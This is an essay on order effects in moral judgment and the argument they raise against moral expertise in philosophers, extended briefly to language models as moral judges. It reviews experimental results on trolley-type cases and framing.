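# Order effects as an argument against moral expertise in philosophers and AI judges

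## The argument from order effects and the terms it uses

An order effect in moral judgment is a difference in people's verdicts caused solely by the order in which they judge a set of cases. Psychologists first documented such effects in ordinary people, and since 2012 researchers have also found them in professional philosophers, including specialists in ethics. Some writers take this as evidence that philosophers have no better moral judgment than anybody else. Whether it is depends on whether a reliable judge of moral cases would give the same verdicts in any order.

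Suppose that two philosophers, Ruth and Daniel, answer a questionnaire about two cases. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and someone can flip a railway switch to divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the boxcar's path, which kills him and slows the boxcar. Ruth reads Push first. She finds the push morally bad, then reads Switch and finds flipping the switch about as bad. Daniel reads Switch first and sees nothing wrong with flipping the switch. He then reads Push and finds the push bad, without inferring from his answer to Switch that it must be fine. After reading the same cases in different orders, they agree about Push but disagree about Switch.

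In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) describes this pattern from an experiment he ran with the psychologist Fiery Cushman. He admits that his summary is somewhat simplified, and many respondents do not follow the pattern. The effect is a difference between groups, and in a later experiment it moved the average rating of Switch by about one point on a seven-point scale.

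### Switch, Push, Drop and the Doctrine of the Double Effect

The cases go back to papers by Philippa Foot (1967) and Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), and philosophers call the puzzle they raise the trolley problem. In Push, unlike in Switch, the agent lays hands on the victim and also uses the victim's body to stop the boxcar. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) separates these factors with a further case, Drop, in which the agent pulls a lever that opens a trap door and drops one person into the boxcar's path. The agent in Drop doesn't touch the victim but still uses the victim's body to stop the boxcar. Respondents rated Push worst and Switch least bad, with Drop in between, so both physical contact and the use of a person seem to affect respondents' judgments.

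Each respondent rated each case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). A verdict is a judgment of this kind about a particular case, given as a number or a word such as "wrong". Agreeing with a general principle does not count as a verdict. A pair's equivalency rating is the share of respondents who give both cases the same number, which includes Ruth but not Daniel.

The usual defence of Daniel's pair of verdicts is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In a stock illustration, one pilot bombs civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while another bombs a military target and foresees that just as many civilians will die. Defenders of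 the doctrine condemn the first raid and permit the second. They reason that diverting the boxcar would save the five even if the side-track were empty, so the death there is a side effect. In Push and Drop, the rescue works only because somebody is in the way, so harming that person is a means of saving the others.

The doctrine excuses a harm that an agent merely foresees only if the good is large enough to offset it and, on plausible versions, the agent also keeps the harm as small as possible. Traditional Catholic versions forbid killing an innocent person as a means under any circumstances, while a secular version may require only a stronger justification.

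Philosophers disagree about whether the doctrine explains the boxcar cases. John Mikhail treats the common pair of verdicts as proof that people implicitly follow some such principle. Alison McIntyre denies that the doctrine can explain why flipping the switch would be permissible. Thomson at first accepted that a bystander may flip the switch, but in 2008 she argued that it would be wrong. If her later view is correct, Ruth is right about Switch and Daniel, who gives the more popular verdict, is wrong. Since philosophers don't agree on which verdicts are correct in these cases, an argument from order effects can't rely on such agreement.

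### What counts as an order effect

"Order effect" can refer to three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. Ruth and Daniel differ because of an effect between cases, in which judging one case changes the verdict on the next. "Order effect" without qualification means this kind. It also occurs in cases that don't involve runaway vehicles. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) discusses a 1996 experiment in which Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron asked people to rate a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. The buyer is a stranger, an acquaintance, or a friend, depending on the version. People who began with the stranger were more likely than people who began with the friend to rate the lie to the friend as worse.

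A within-case order effect is a difference in judgment caused by the order in which a single case presents the same facts. Readers of Switch, for example, might judge it differently depending on whether they read first about the five people or about the person on the side-track. An option-position effect is a difference caused by the order of the answer options. Respondents might choose "permissible" more often when it is listed above "impermissible" than when it is listed below.

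The order of the answer options is the easiest to call irrelevant, because an option's position on the page carries no information about the boxcar. The order of the cases is less clearly irrelevant. Someone who has just judged Push has already reached a verdict, perhaps for a reason that may also bear on Switch. An experiment that shuffles the answers therefore cannot replace one that shuffles the cases.

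Many authors count order effects among framing effects, which are changes in judgment caused by how a problem is presented when the relevant information stays the same. The best-known example is wording: people approve more readily of diverting the trolley when the act is described as saving five people than when it is described as killing one.

Order invariance, the opposite of an order effect, means giving the same verdicts whatever order the cases come in. A judge can be order-invariant without having good judgment, for example by answering "wrong" to every case. Critics of philosophers argue that a lack of invariance shows a lack of reliability. They also draw conclusions about individuals from differences between groups. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that every earlier experiment on moral framing compared different people and never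 tested the same person in both conditions. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between two groups to order, but it doesn't show whether a particular person would have answered differently if the order had changed.

### Three senses of moral expertise

"Moral expertise" is also ambiguous. Unless another sense is named, it means here the ability to reach correct moral verdicts more reliably than ordinary people. It can also mean knowledge of moral theories, or skill with moral arguments, such as noticing that two beliefs conflict or that a word has changed its meaning between premise and conclusion. A person can have one of these without the others. *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (Singer 2015) quotes a comparison by the philosopher C. D. Broad, who thought that ethical theory helps us to act rightly no more than the mathematics of a golf ball's flight helps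 us to play golf. Broad was writing about action, but the same could be true of verdicts. A person who has lectured on the Doctrine of the Double Effect for decades might be no better than anyone else at telling which killings are wrong.

Peter Singer's *Moral Experts* (1972) is an early defence of the claim that philosophers have an advantage. Singer was answering Broad and A. J. Ayer, who denied that giving people guidance was a moral philosopher's business. He replied that wherever a society's moral code is imperfect or silent, a good person has to work out what to do. This is hard, he said, because it requires gathering facts, judging which are relevant, combining them with one's basic moral position, and guarding against bias. Someone deciding whether to eat meat, for instance, needs to know how animals suffer and how farmers rear them, and has to avoid being biased by a liking for meat.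 Singer therefore expected a person who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has ample time, to reach soundly based conclusions more often than someone who lacks both.

Singer here infers something close to reliable verdicts from skill with arguments, and order effects bear on that inference because they are a form of bias. If the order of two familiar cases sways philosophers as much as it sways anyone else, their knowledge of moral concepts has not protected them against at least one influence that most of them would presumably reject. In 2012 Schwitzgebel drew a harsher conclusion, that philosophers may use their skill chiefly to find principles that rationalise verdicts they reached for other reasons. He based this partly on signs that order also affected whether philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect. The 2015 study did not reproduce that result, so his conclusion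 has weaker support than the finding that order affects philosophers' verdicts.

### The four premises

The argument against philosophers' moral expertise runs as follows.

1. Philosophers' verdicts shift with order as much as other people's.
2. Order is irrelevant to whether a verdict is correct.
3. To the extent that irrelevant factors sway a judge, the judge is unreliable.
4. Moral expertise requires greater reliability than ordinary people have.

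Experiments can test Premise 1. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared philosophers with two other groups on several kinds of case and found order effects of similar size in all three groups. Their 2015 study again did not find that philosophers were less affected by order.

Premise 2 seems obviously true. Whether it is wrong to flip the switch depends on what happens to the six people on the tracks and on what the agent does and intends, and none of that changes when a reader reads the cases in a different order. Demaree-Cotton makes a parallel point about wording, arguing that anyone who judges that turning the trolley is wrong is committed to judging it wrong when they hear the story in a Scottish accent.

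But the truism is only about the boxcar. Critics also need it to be true that Ruth has no good reason to let her verdict on Switch depend on having judged Push first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman call order a "presumably irrelevant" factor, say they are assuming philosophers would not endorse its influence on reflection, and grant that order effects might turn out to be rational. They could be rational in at least two ways. First, Push may draw a reader's attention to a feature that Switch had all along, that the agent acts and somebody dies as a result. The philosopher Sam Rickless suggested something close to this in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. Second, many philosophers think people should adjust their verdicts and principles to one another until they fit, a state John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Where the adjusting ends may depend on where it began, which is called path dependence.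 If either consideration justifies Ruth, premise 2 remains true of the boxcar but does not count against her.

Premise 3 makes an answer key unnecessary. Demaree-Cotton defines a frame as determining a person's belief if the person would have held an inconsistent belief had only the frame changed. Two inconsistent verdicts on the same case cannot both be true. A judge whose verdict on Switch changes with the order is therefore right in at most one of the two orders, whichever verdict is correct, and a judge who is wrong at least half the time is not reliable.

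This reasoning applies only to the verdicts that would flip. If a change of order would reverse three verdicts in a hundred, the reasoning doesn't threaten the other ninety-seven. Demaree-Cotton therefore holds that moral beliefs are unreliable only when they are sufficiently likely to depend on the frame in this way. The words "to the extent" limit premise 3 in the same way.

Premise 4 follows from the definition of moral expertise as greater reliability. It would be false in the other two senses, because somebody can be an expert on Kant, or very good at finding the flaw in an argument, without reaching more reliable moral verdicts than anyone else.

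### Three conclusions

People draw conclusions of different strengths from these premises. The weakest is that philosophers' verdicts on such cases are no more stable than other people's, because the order of the cases affects both about equally. This follows from Premise 1 alone. Because it is only about stability, it would hold even if order were an excellent reason for changing one's mind.

A stronger conclusion is that philosophers' verdicts on such cases are unreliable. This also requires premises 2 and 3, and it changes what matters in premise 1. The comparison with other people is no longer relevant, since a verdict can be unreliable whether or not other people's verdicts are better. The size of the shift now matters, and "as much as other people's" does not specify it. If other people's verdicts barely shifted, philosophers' verdicts could shift as much and still be reliable.

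The four premises together do not quite establish the strongest conclusion, that nobody should defer to philosophers on moral questions. The premises concern only a few kinds of puzzle case, and moral questions cover much more than these. Also, people who are equally sensitive to order need not be equally reliable overall. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, order leads ordinary people to the wrong verdict in 10, and confusion about facts or concepts misleads them in another 20. If order misleads philosophers in the same 10 cases but confusion misleads them in only another 5, they are right in 85 cases, while ordinary people are right in 70.

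Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, grant a possibility of this sort. They reply that philosophers who rely on it should provide some evidence for it, and that this evidence will be hard to find because there is no generally accepted method of checking whether moral claims are true. The demand is fair, but the critics face the same difficulty. Without an independent check on the verdicts, the experiments can remove a reason to believe that philosophers are better judges, but they cannot establish that philosophers are not.

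People can also have reasons to defer to philosophers other than the reliability of their verdicts. A hospital's ethics committee might sensibly take a philosopher's word that an argument equivocates, or that a proposed policy conflicts with a principle the committee already accepts, and still reach its own verdict. Schwitzgebel and Cushman write of a prima facie challenge to certain optimistic views about how well philosophers assess such scenarios. Their position is somewhere between the weakest conclusion and the claim of unreliability, and so falls short of the strongest conclusion.

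### Where the argument came from

The part about irrelevant factors owes most to Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's "Framing Moral Intuitions" (2008), which was not aimed at philosophers in particular. His target was moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. Demaree-Cotton sets out his reasoning in five steps:

1. If people form moral intuitions under conditions that make them unreliable, and ought to know it, then those intuitions need inferential confirmation, meaning support from other beliefs, before they count as justified.
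2. Wherever framing effects influence moral intuitions, the intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects influence moral intuitions in a wide range of situations.
4. People ought to be aware of this.
5. So in those situations nobody's moral intuitions are justified unless other beliefs support them.

This still allows that an unconfirmed intuition can be true, and that a person who finds independent support for it may keep holding it. It applies to everyone who has moral intuitions, not just to one profession. Demaree-Cotton accepts the opening step for the sake of argument, but objects that Sinnott-Armstrong calls the probability of error "large" without working out from the studies how large it is.

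Nearly all the early experiments tested ordinary people, usually university students. This gave philosophers a ready reply, the expertise defence, which holds that lay people's unstable verdicts are no evidence about trained philosophers. In *Are Philosophers Expert Intuiters?*, Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) answered that this defence depends on the substantive empirical claim that philosophical training protects well enough against such mistakes. They reviewed the psychological literature on expertise and found no good reason there to accept the claim. Tobia and colleagues, following them, divide the claim into two requirements, that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that they are better.

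In 2010 the dispute was about who had to produce evidence. Weinberg and colleagues had argued from the psychology of expertise in general, so an advocate of the defence could still hope that philosophers' judgments would prove steady when tested on cases from their own field. Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran such a test in 2012, and their result became premise 1 of the argument.

### The same argument for an AI judge

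An AI judge is a language model that someone asks for a moral verdict, and the same argument can be applied to it. Its premises are that (1) the model's verdicts shift with order as much as people's do, (2) order is irrelevant to whether a verdict is correct, (3) a judge is unreliable to the extent that irrelevant factors sway it, and (4) moral expertise requires greater reliability than ordinary people have. The possible conclusions are again that the model is no steadier than people, that its verdicts on such cases are unreliable, and that nobody should defer to it. Premise 1 is now a claim about a particular model, and researchers can test it in a way they cannot test Ruth, by giving the same model Push first in one session and Switch first in a fresh one. One case can affect the verdict on another only if the earlier case is still in the model's context, which is the text it processes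 when it answers and often includes its own earlier answers. A model may also give conflicting verdicts when a researcher runs the identical prompt twice, and researchers have to allow for this repeat-run disagreement before attributing a difference to order.

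## What the experiments on professional philosophers found

Premise 1 is about how much order shifts philosophers' verdicts compared with other people's. The evidence that order shifts philosophers' verdicts at all is stronger than the evidence about how they compare with other people. Most of this evidence comes from the two online experiments that Schwitzgebel and Cushman published in 2012 and 2015. Later researchers tested philosophers for other kinds of bias, with more mixed results.

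### The 2012 experiment

In the first experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared three groups sorted by self-reported education, as Rini explains in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*. Philosophers had a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, other academics had an advanced degree in another field, and the third group had no advanced degree. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also looked separately at the 91 philosophers with a PhD and a specialisation or competence in ethics, since these were the most likely moral experts in the sample.

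Respondents judged three kinds of paired cases. The double-effect pairs resembled Push and Switch. The action-omission pairs compared a harmful act with a failure to help. In one case, a person snatches a life vest from someone who is drowning, and in the other, a person fails to offer the drowning person his own. The third kind concerned moral luck, the idea that how much blame people deserve can depend on results they don't control. In one such pair, a drunk driver hits a tree in one case and an equally drunk driver hits a girl in the other. Every respondent read both cases in a pair, but the order varied between respondents.

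The table below shows the equivalency ratings for the pair that resembled Push and Switch. The last row is a subset of the row above it.

| Respondents | Same rating for both cases, Switch first | Same rating for both cases, Push first |
|---|---|---|
| No graduate degree | 53% | 68% |
| Graduate degree in another field | 55% | 71% |
| Graduate degree in philosophy | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy PhD with specialisation or competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

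Reading Push first raised the equivalency rating by 15 points among people without a graduate degree, by 16 among other academics and by 19 among philosophers. Chance could easily produce such small differences between the groups. It could also explain the larger rise among the ethicists, because the 91 of them were split between two orders and each percentage is based on only about 45 answers.

In the moral-luck and action-omission cases, order effects were also about the same size in philosophers as in the comparison groups. Across all the cases, philosophers tended to show slightly larger effects, though this tendency was only marginally significant. Anyone who expected training to make these verdicts more stable would have predicted smaller effects in philosophers.

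### The 2015 experiment

Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their second experiment to try to eliminate the effect. They collected email addresses from the websites of American university departments, leaving out people they had contacted for the first study. They received responses from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 94% had a PhD, and 104 were professors who specialised in ethics. Because 87% of the comparison group also had PhDs, a difference between the two groups would have been hard to attribute to education in general.

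Each respondent read Switch and one other case, either Push or Drop, in random order, and rated both on the seven-point scale, where 4 means neither good nor bad. Schwitzgebel and Cushman chose runaway-boxcar cases because they thought most philosophers would recognise them at once. Someone who knows the trolley literature and reads Switch first can guess that a case like Push is coming and decide in advance whether to treat the two alike.

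Order still affected the ratings, which are averaged here across philosophers and non-philosophers. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift of 0.62 standard deviations that took it from the good side of the midpoint to just over the bad side. The other two cases moved less, and in the opposite direction. Push fell from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second, and Drop fell from 4.8 to 4.3. The rating of whichever case came second moved towards that of the case before it. Switch moved furthest, perhaps because people have firmer views about pushing someone.

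The equivalency ratings, which also combine the groups, shifted with order by roughly as much as in 2012. The share of respondents who gave Push and Switch the same rating rose from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the share rose from 46% to 70%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman left out the 2% of respondents who rated Switch worse than its companion. A much smaller share rated Push and Switch the same than in 2012, when over half of every group except the ethicists did so even with Switch first. The share of people who see the two cases as equivalent therefore seems to depend a good deal on the questionnaire, but putting Push first has raised it by a fairly steady 15 to 25 points or so.

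### Reflection, familiarity and specialisation

A hurried answer might be a poor guide to what a philosopher thinks on reflection, so half the respondents went into a reflection condition. They were told to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and to think about how they would respond to variants of the case or other descriptions of it. After reading a case, they had to wait another 15 seconds before answering, with the text still on the screen.

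The median respondent in the reflection condition spent 98 seconds on the first case and 66 on the second, about double the 49 and 34 seconds in the control condition. Reflection also led more people to distinguish between the cases. In the reflection condition, 39% rated the two cases the same, compared with 54% of people who weren't asked to reflect. Yet Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection reduced the effect of which case people read first, in philosophers or in anyone else.

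Fifteen seconds is a short time for reflection, but a philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years has already thought about it at length. Rini had argued against the 2012 study that such people should simply remember their usual answer, so an order effect among them needs a special explanation. The 2015 questionnaire therefore asked about familiarity. Of the philosophers, 77% said they already knew trolley problems and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on the subject before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise on it.

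None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than the remaining philosophers, and if anything their effects tended to be larger. The clearest example is the 99 professors specialising in ethics who gave usable pairs of ratings. Of these, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first, and 56% did when Push or Drop came first. Among the other 376 philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%.

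This is weak evidence that specialising in ethics makes a person's verdicts less stable. The difference between the specialists and their colleagues fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). It was also one of eleven such comparisons between subgroups of philosophers, and with that many there is a fair chance that at least one will look striking by accident. Schwitzgebel and Cushman ask readers to treat these results with caution. A modest protective effect of expertise could also have gone unnoticed among only a hundred people. But none showed up on any of the measures, and the philosophers who reported a stable opinion were apparently wrong to think it would keep their ratings steady.

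The comparison between philosophers and non-philosophers rests on larger samples, and its results are more mixed than the phrase "as much as other people's" suggests. On the average ratings, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no significant difference in the size of the order effect for Push, Drop or Switch, though their sample gave them at least a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference. On the equivalency ratings, philosophers showed a trend towards smaller order effects (p = .08). A gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time if order affected both groups equally.

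If about half of each group read the cases in each order, the published percentages imply that the equivalency rating rose by around 14 points among all the philosophers together (from roughly 39% to 53%) and by around 27 points among the non-philosophers (from roughly 33% to 60%). These are rough calculations from rounded figures, but they leave open the possibility that philosophers were only about half as susceptible as other academics on this measure. The 2012 figures lean slightly the other way, so the two experiments together neither firmly support an advantage for philosophers nor rule one out.

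### Order and the Doctrine of the Double Effect

The most widely discussed result from 2012 concerned the Doctrine of the Double Effect. At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether using one person's death as a means of saving several others is morally better than, worse than, or the same as causing a death as a side effect of saving them. They counted "worse" as endorsing the doctrine. According to *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, 62% of the philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first (p = .02).

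The gap widened when the order of a second pair pushed in the same direction. Among philosophers who read both the boxcar pair and a moral-luck pair in the orders that encourage different ratings for the two cases, 70% endorsed the doctrine. Among those who read both pairs in the orders that encourage equal ratings, 28% did. For philosophers with a PhD and a specialisation or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Both groups had read all the same cases by the time they considered the doctrine.

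This result led Schwitzgebel to charge that philosophers rationalise their verdicts. Someone who has just rated Push and Switch differently will find a doctrine that distinguishes them attractive, whereas someone who has rated them equally has a reason to reject it. Non-philosophers showed no such pattern with this doctrine, and Schwitzgebel suspected that many of them never noticed its connection with the boxcar cases. On this account, philosophical skill could make order effects worse by spreading them from verdicts about cases to theories.

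The evidence was already mixed in 2012. Order also affected philosophers' endorsement of a principle about moral luck, but not their endorsement of one about actions and omissions. Non-philosophers showed the reverse pattern.

The effect on the doctrine did not replicate in 2015. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after reading Push or Drop first, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 12 points in the opposite direction to 6 points in the predicted one, so an effect of 16 points, as in 2012, is unlikely under the conditions of the second experiment.

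The conditions in 2015 were different, however. Respondents answered two unrelated questions about saving lives between the boxcar cases and the question about the doctrine. They read no moral-luck or action-omission cases, and half were told to reflect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that any of these differences might have mattered. Only 66 philosophers took the second questionnaire under conditions close to those of the first. They saw Push rather than Drop, were not told to reflect, and did not know of earlier research on philosophers' responses. About 55% of them endorsed the doctrine in each order, but the confidence interval for the order effect is wide enough to include both no effect and one as large as the original.

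The second experiment also asked about another principle, whether harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better than, worse than, or the same as harming them less directly. Philosophers' answers did not vary with the order of the cases, but they did vary with which case they had read. Of those who had read Drop, 32% said that personal harm was better, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. So a philosopher's stated principles may depend somewhat on which examples are fresh in mind. For the more specific claim that the order of the boxcar cases changes what philosophers think of the Doctrine of the Double Effect, there is one positive result and one failed replication.

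Premise 1, which concerns only verdicts, doesn't need that claim.

### Other influences on philosophers' verdicts

The two unrelated questions in the 2015 study were versions of a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1981. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Some respondents read that Programme A will save 200 people for certain, while Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read the same options described by the number of deaths, so 600 people die under Programme A. People tend to choose Programme A when they read about lives saved and Programme B when they read about deaths.

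The wording of a problem influenced philosophers' choices no less than non-philosophers'. On the first problem they read, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% when they were described as lives saved. For non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%. Each respondent then answered a second problem with the opposite wording. One problem was about a disease and the other about a nuclear accident, and either could come first. The order also mattered, as second answers tended to shift towards the option people had preferred under the first wording. Philosophers were again no less affected than the comparison group, and reflection did not reduce the effect.

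The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If the respondents read them that way, the two descriptions aren't equivalent, and it could be reasonable to gamble under one and play safe under the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect whether it came first or second, which it did not. They add that experts on framing presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact, but they leave open that some other reading might make the responses rational.

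Philosophers do reason better than other people at some tasks. The same paper cites research in which they did unusually well on short mathematical problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and a study in which philosophy graduate students were better than others at evaluating arguments and evidence. But whatever produces these advantages didn't stop order and wording from affecting their verdicts. Philosophers don't seem to be the only experts affected, since one study found intelligence analysts more prone to framing effects than college students.

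Tobia and colleagues tested philosophers for the actor-observer bias, the tendency to judge an act differently depending on whether one imagines oneself or someone else doing it. One of their two cases comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A traveller in a South American town finds a captain about to execute twenty villagers. The captain offers to let the other nineteen go if the traveller kills one. In some participants' version the traveller was "you", and in others' he was a man named Jim. Participants judged whether the traveller was morally obligated to shoot.

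Among 40 undergraduates, 19% said they would be obligated to shoot, and 53% said Jim would be. The pattern was reversed among 62 professional philosophers, of whom 36% said they would be obligated and 9% said Jim would be. The second experiment used a case like Switch and asked whether it was permissible to divert the trolley. Of 49 philosophers, 89% said yes when the bystander was "you" and 64% when he was "John". Earlier research by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz had found the opposite pattern in undergraduates, with 65% saying yes for "you" and 90% for "John".

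Tobia and colleagues took the reversal to mean that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's but are no better. They considered the reply that the change of person might be relevant, for example because philosophers think their own motives are better than a stranger's. They answered that someone would have to show both that philosophers believe this and that the belief is true. A simpler possibility is that the samples were too small. If about half of the 62 philosophers read about Jim, the 9% who thought he had to shoot were only about three people.

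Later evidence favours the simpler explanation. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested for the actor-observer bias in a large online experiment with moral philosophers and lay people, and found no significant effect in either group. They concluded that it is probably not a real effect, and noted that another attempt to replicate it had also failed. So the actor-observer bias reported in philosophers isn't good evidence for anything like premise 1.

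The actor-observer bias was one of five influences that Horvath and Wiegmann tested in that preregistered experiment. The first was how a question describes an outcome. Carl, standing on a pier, can make loud noises to divert a shark from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman who is swimming in between. Participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. They also answered a problem like Tversky and Kahneman's, along with cases adapted from two effects known from research on consumer choice. One was mental accounting, where people treat the same cost differently depending on which budget they assign it to. The other was the decoy effect, where adding an inferior option changes which of the others people prefer.

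Across the five scenarios combined, the manipulation influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger in lay people, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. By the ordinary two-sided test, the manipulation significantly affected philosophers only in the version of Tversky and Kahneman's problem, and lay people in both that scenario and the shark scenario. On a more lenient one-sided test, it significantly affected philosophers in three of the five scenarios and lay people in four.

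Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that moral philosophers do have an advantage in some cases, the best example being the shark case. That may well be right, but their evidence is weak. An effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the groups don't differ significantly from each other, and they didn't correct for having tested several effects at once. One of them granted in a discussion of the results that the shark finding would not remain significant after such a correction, though he expected other researchers to replicate it. Even if the advantage is real, they think it does little to help the expertise defence, because nobody can tell without experiments which biases philosophers have escaped. A defender would have to test for the advantage separately for each influence.

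Their experiment did not directly test order effects, because every participant read the five scenarios in the same sequence. Some other studies of philosophers did not test them either. Horvath and Wiegmann mention a finding by Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer that irrelevant options also influence philosophers' verdicts. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, linked philosophers' judgments about free will to their personalities, particularly extraversion, and concluded that the expertise defence fails in at least some important cases. But a personality trait stays with a person from one questionnaire to the next, so an extraverted philosopher could give the same verdicts whatever order the scenarios came in and still be wrong because of his extraversion.

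### What premise 1 may claim

The effects of wording, perspective and personality differ too much to be combined with order effects as evidence of one general weakness. Some are strong in philosophers, one has probably disappeared on further testing, and philosophers may resist another better than lay people do. The case for premise 1 therefore has to rest on the experiments that varied the order of cases.

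The two experiments found that order substantially shifts philosophers' verdicts on several kinds of well-known puzzle case, and neither established that it shifts them less than other people's. This is somewhat weaker than the usual claim, that order affects philosophers as much as other people. The usual claim fits the 2012 results and the average ratings from 2015, but on the 2015 equivalency ratings philosophers may have shifted only about half as far as other people.

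Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran both experiments, the second with almost entirely American respondents. They were surprised to find no level of expertise that reduced the effect. They still doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson would rate Push and Switch the same in one order and differently in the other. Their data can't settle this, because a survey of several hundred philosophers shows little about the few who have spent years writing on these cases. They also made a preliminary check of whether the order in which published papers on the trolley problem present the cases correlates with the view the author defends. In the comments under *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel reported that no strong relationship had appeared.

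The uncertainty about the comparison matters most for the weakest conclusion, that philosophers' verdicts are no more stable than anyone else's. If philosophers were half as susceptible to order as other academics, that conclusion would be false for these cases. This would have less effect on the charge that philosophers' verdicts are unreliable, which depends on how much their own verdicts change. Among the ethics specialists in the 2015 study, the equivalency rating more than doubled when Switch came second.

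## Why judging one case first changes the verdict on the next

Ruth and Daniel agree about Push and disagree about Switch. Experiments on people without philosophical training show the same pattern. They judge Switch more harshly after judging Push, but judging Switch first has little effect on their verdict on Push. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and which one is right matters for premise 2 because only some would give Ruth a reason for her harsher verdict on Switch.

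### The asymmetry in lay people

Petrinovich and O'Neill published an early set of experiments in 1996. One group read Switch, then a case in which scanning a healthy person's brain would kill him but save five dying people, then a case in which a surgeon could cut up a healthy person and give his organs to five patients. Another group read the same cases in reverse. On a scale from −5 to +5, agreement with acting in Switch averaged 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came last. Ratings of the two medical cases hardly changed. In a second set of cases, which ended with Push, order changed the ratings of Switch and of an intermediate case, but not of Push.

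Petrinovich and O'Neill did not describe their results this way, and their statistical test on the first set of cases found nothing significant. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) found the asymmetry when they reanalysed the data case by case in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*. They also noticed it in other researchers' results, which matters because it is easy to find a pattern when looking back through old data. In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of participants accepted diverting the trolley when Switch came first, and 78% did after Push. The share who accepted the push was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

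Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 50 people in Göttingen. In each case, a runaway train threatens three railway workers, and an employee, Karl, can save them at the cost of one stranger's life. The researchers placed three cases, Trap, Redirect and Run Over, between Push and Switch, so that each case differed only slightly from its neighbours. Half the participants judged the cases from Push to Switch, and the other half judged them in reverse order. Another 100 students each rated a single case. The table shows average answers to whether Karl should act, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely").

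| Case | Rated alone | Sequence starting with Switch | Sequence starting with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

People who started with Switch gave much the same ratings as people who read only one case. Starting with Push lowered the ratings of every case that followed. Of the 25 people who started with Push, 20 disapproved of pushing, and 17 of those still disapproved of acting when they reached Switch. Of the 25 who started with Switch, 17 approved of acting, but 11 of those disapproved of pushing when they reached Push.

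The effect is usually smaller when Switch comes straight after Push. In *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) tested 172 people on the two cases alone, and the average rating for Switch fell from 4.40 to 3.51. Wiegmann and colleagues attribute their larger effect to the small steps between cases, which they say made it hard for participants to see any case as fundamentally different from Push. They may be right, but they did not vary the size of the steps, and their participants judged four cases before Switch instead of one.

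Ratings of Push may also be less stable than they appear in the table. A shift of a third of a point would be easy to miss with 25 people in each order, and ratings of Push did shift by about that much in the much larger 2015 sample of philosophers and other academics. The evidence better supports treating the asymmetry as a difference of degree.

### Emotion carried over from Push

Joshua Greene and his collaborators found that cases like Push activate brain regions associated with emotion more than cases like Switch do. The asymmetry may arise because Push arouses an aversion that lingers while the participant reads Switch and makes flipping the switch seem worse, whereas Switch arouses too little feeling to affect the verdict on Push.

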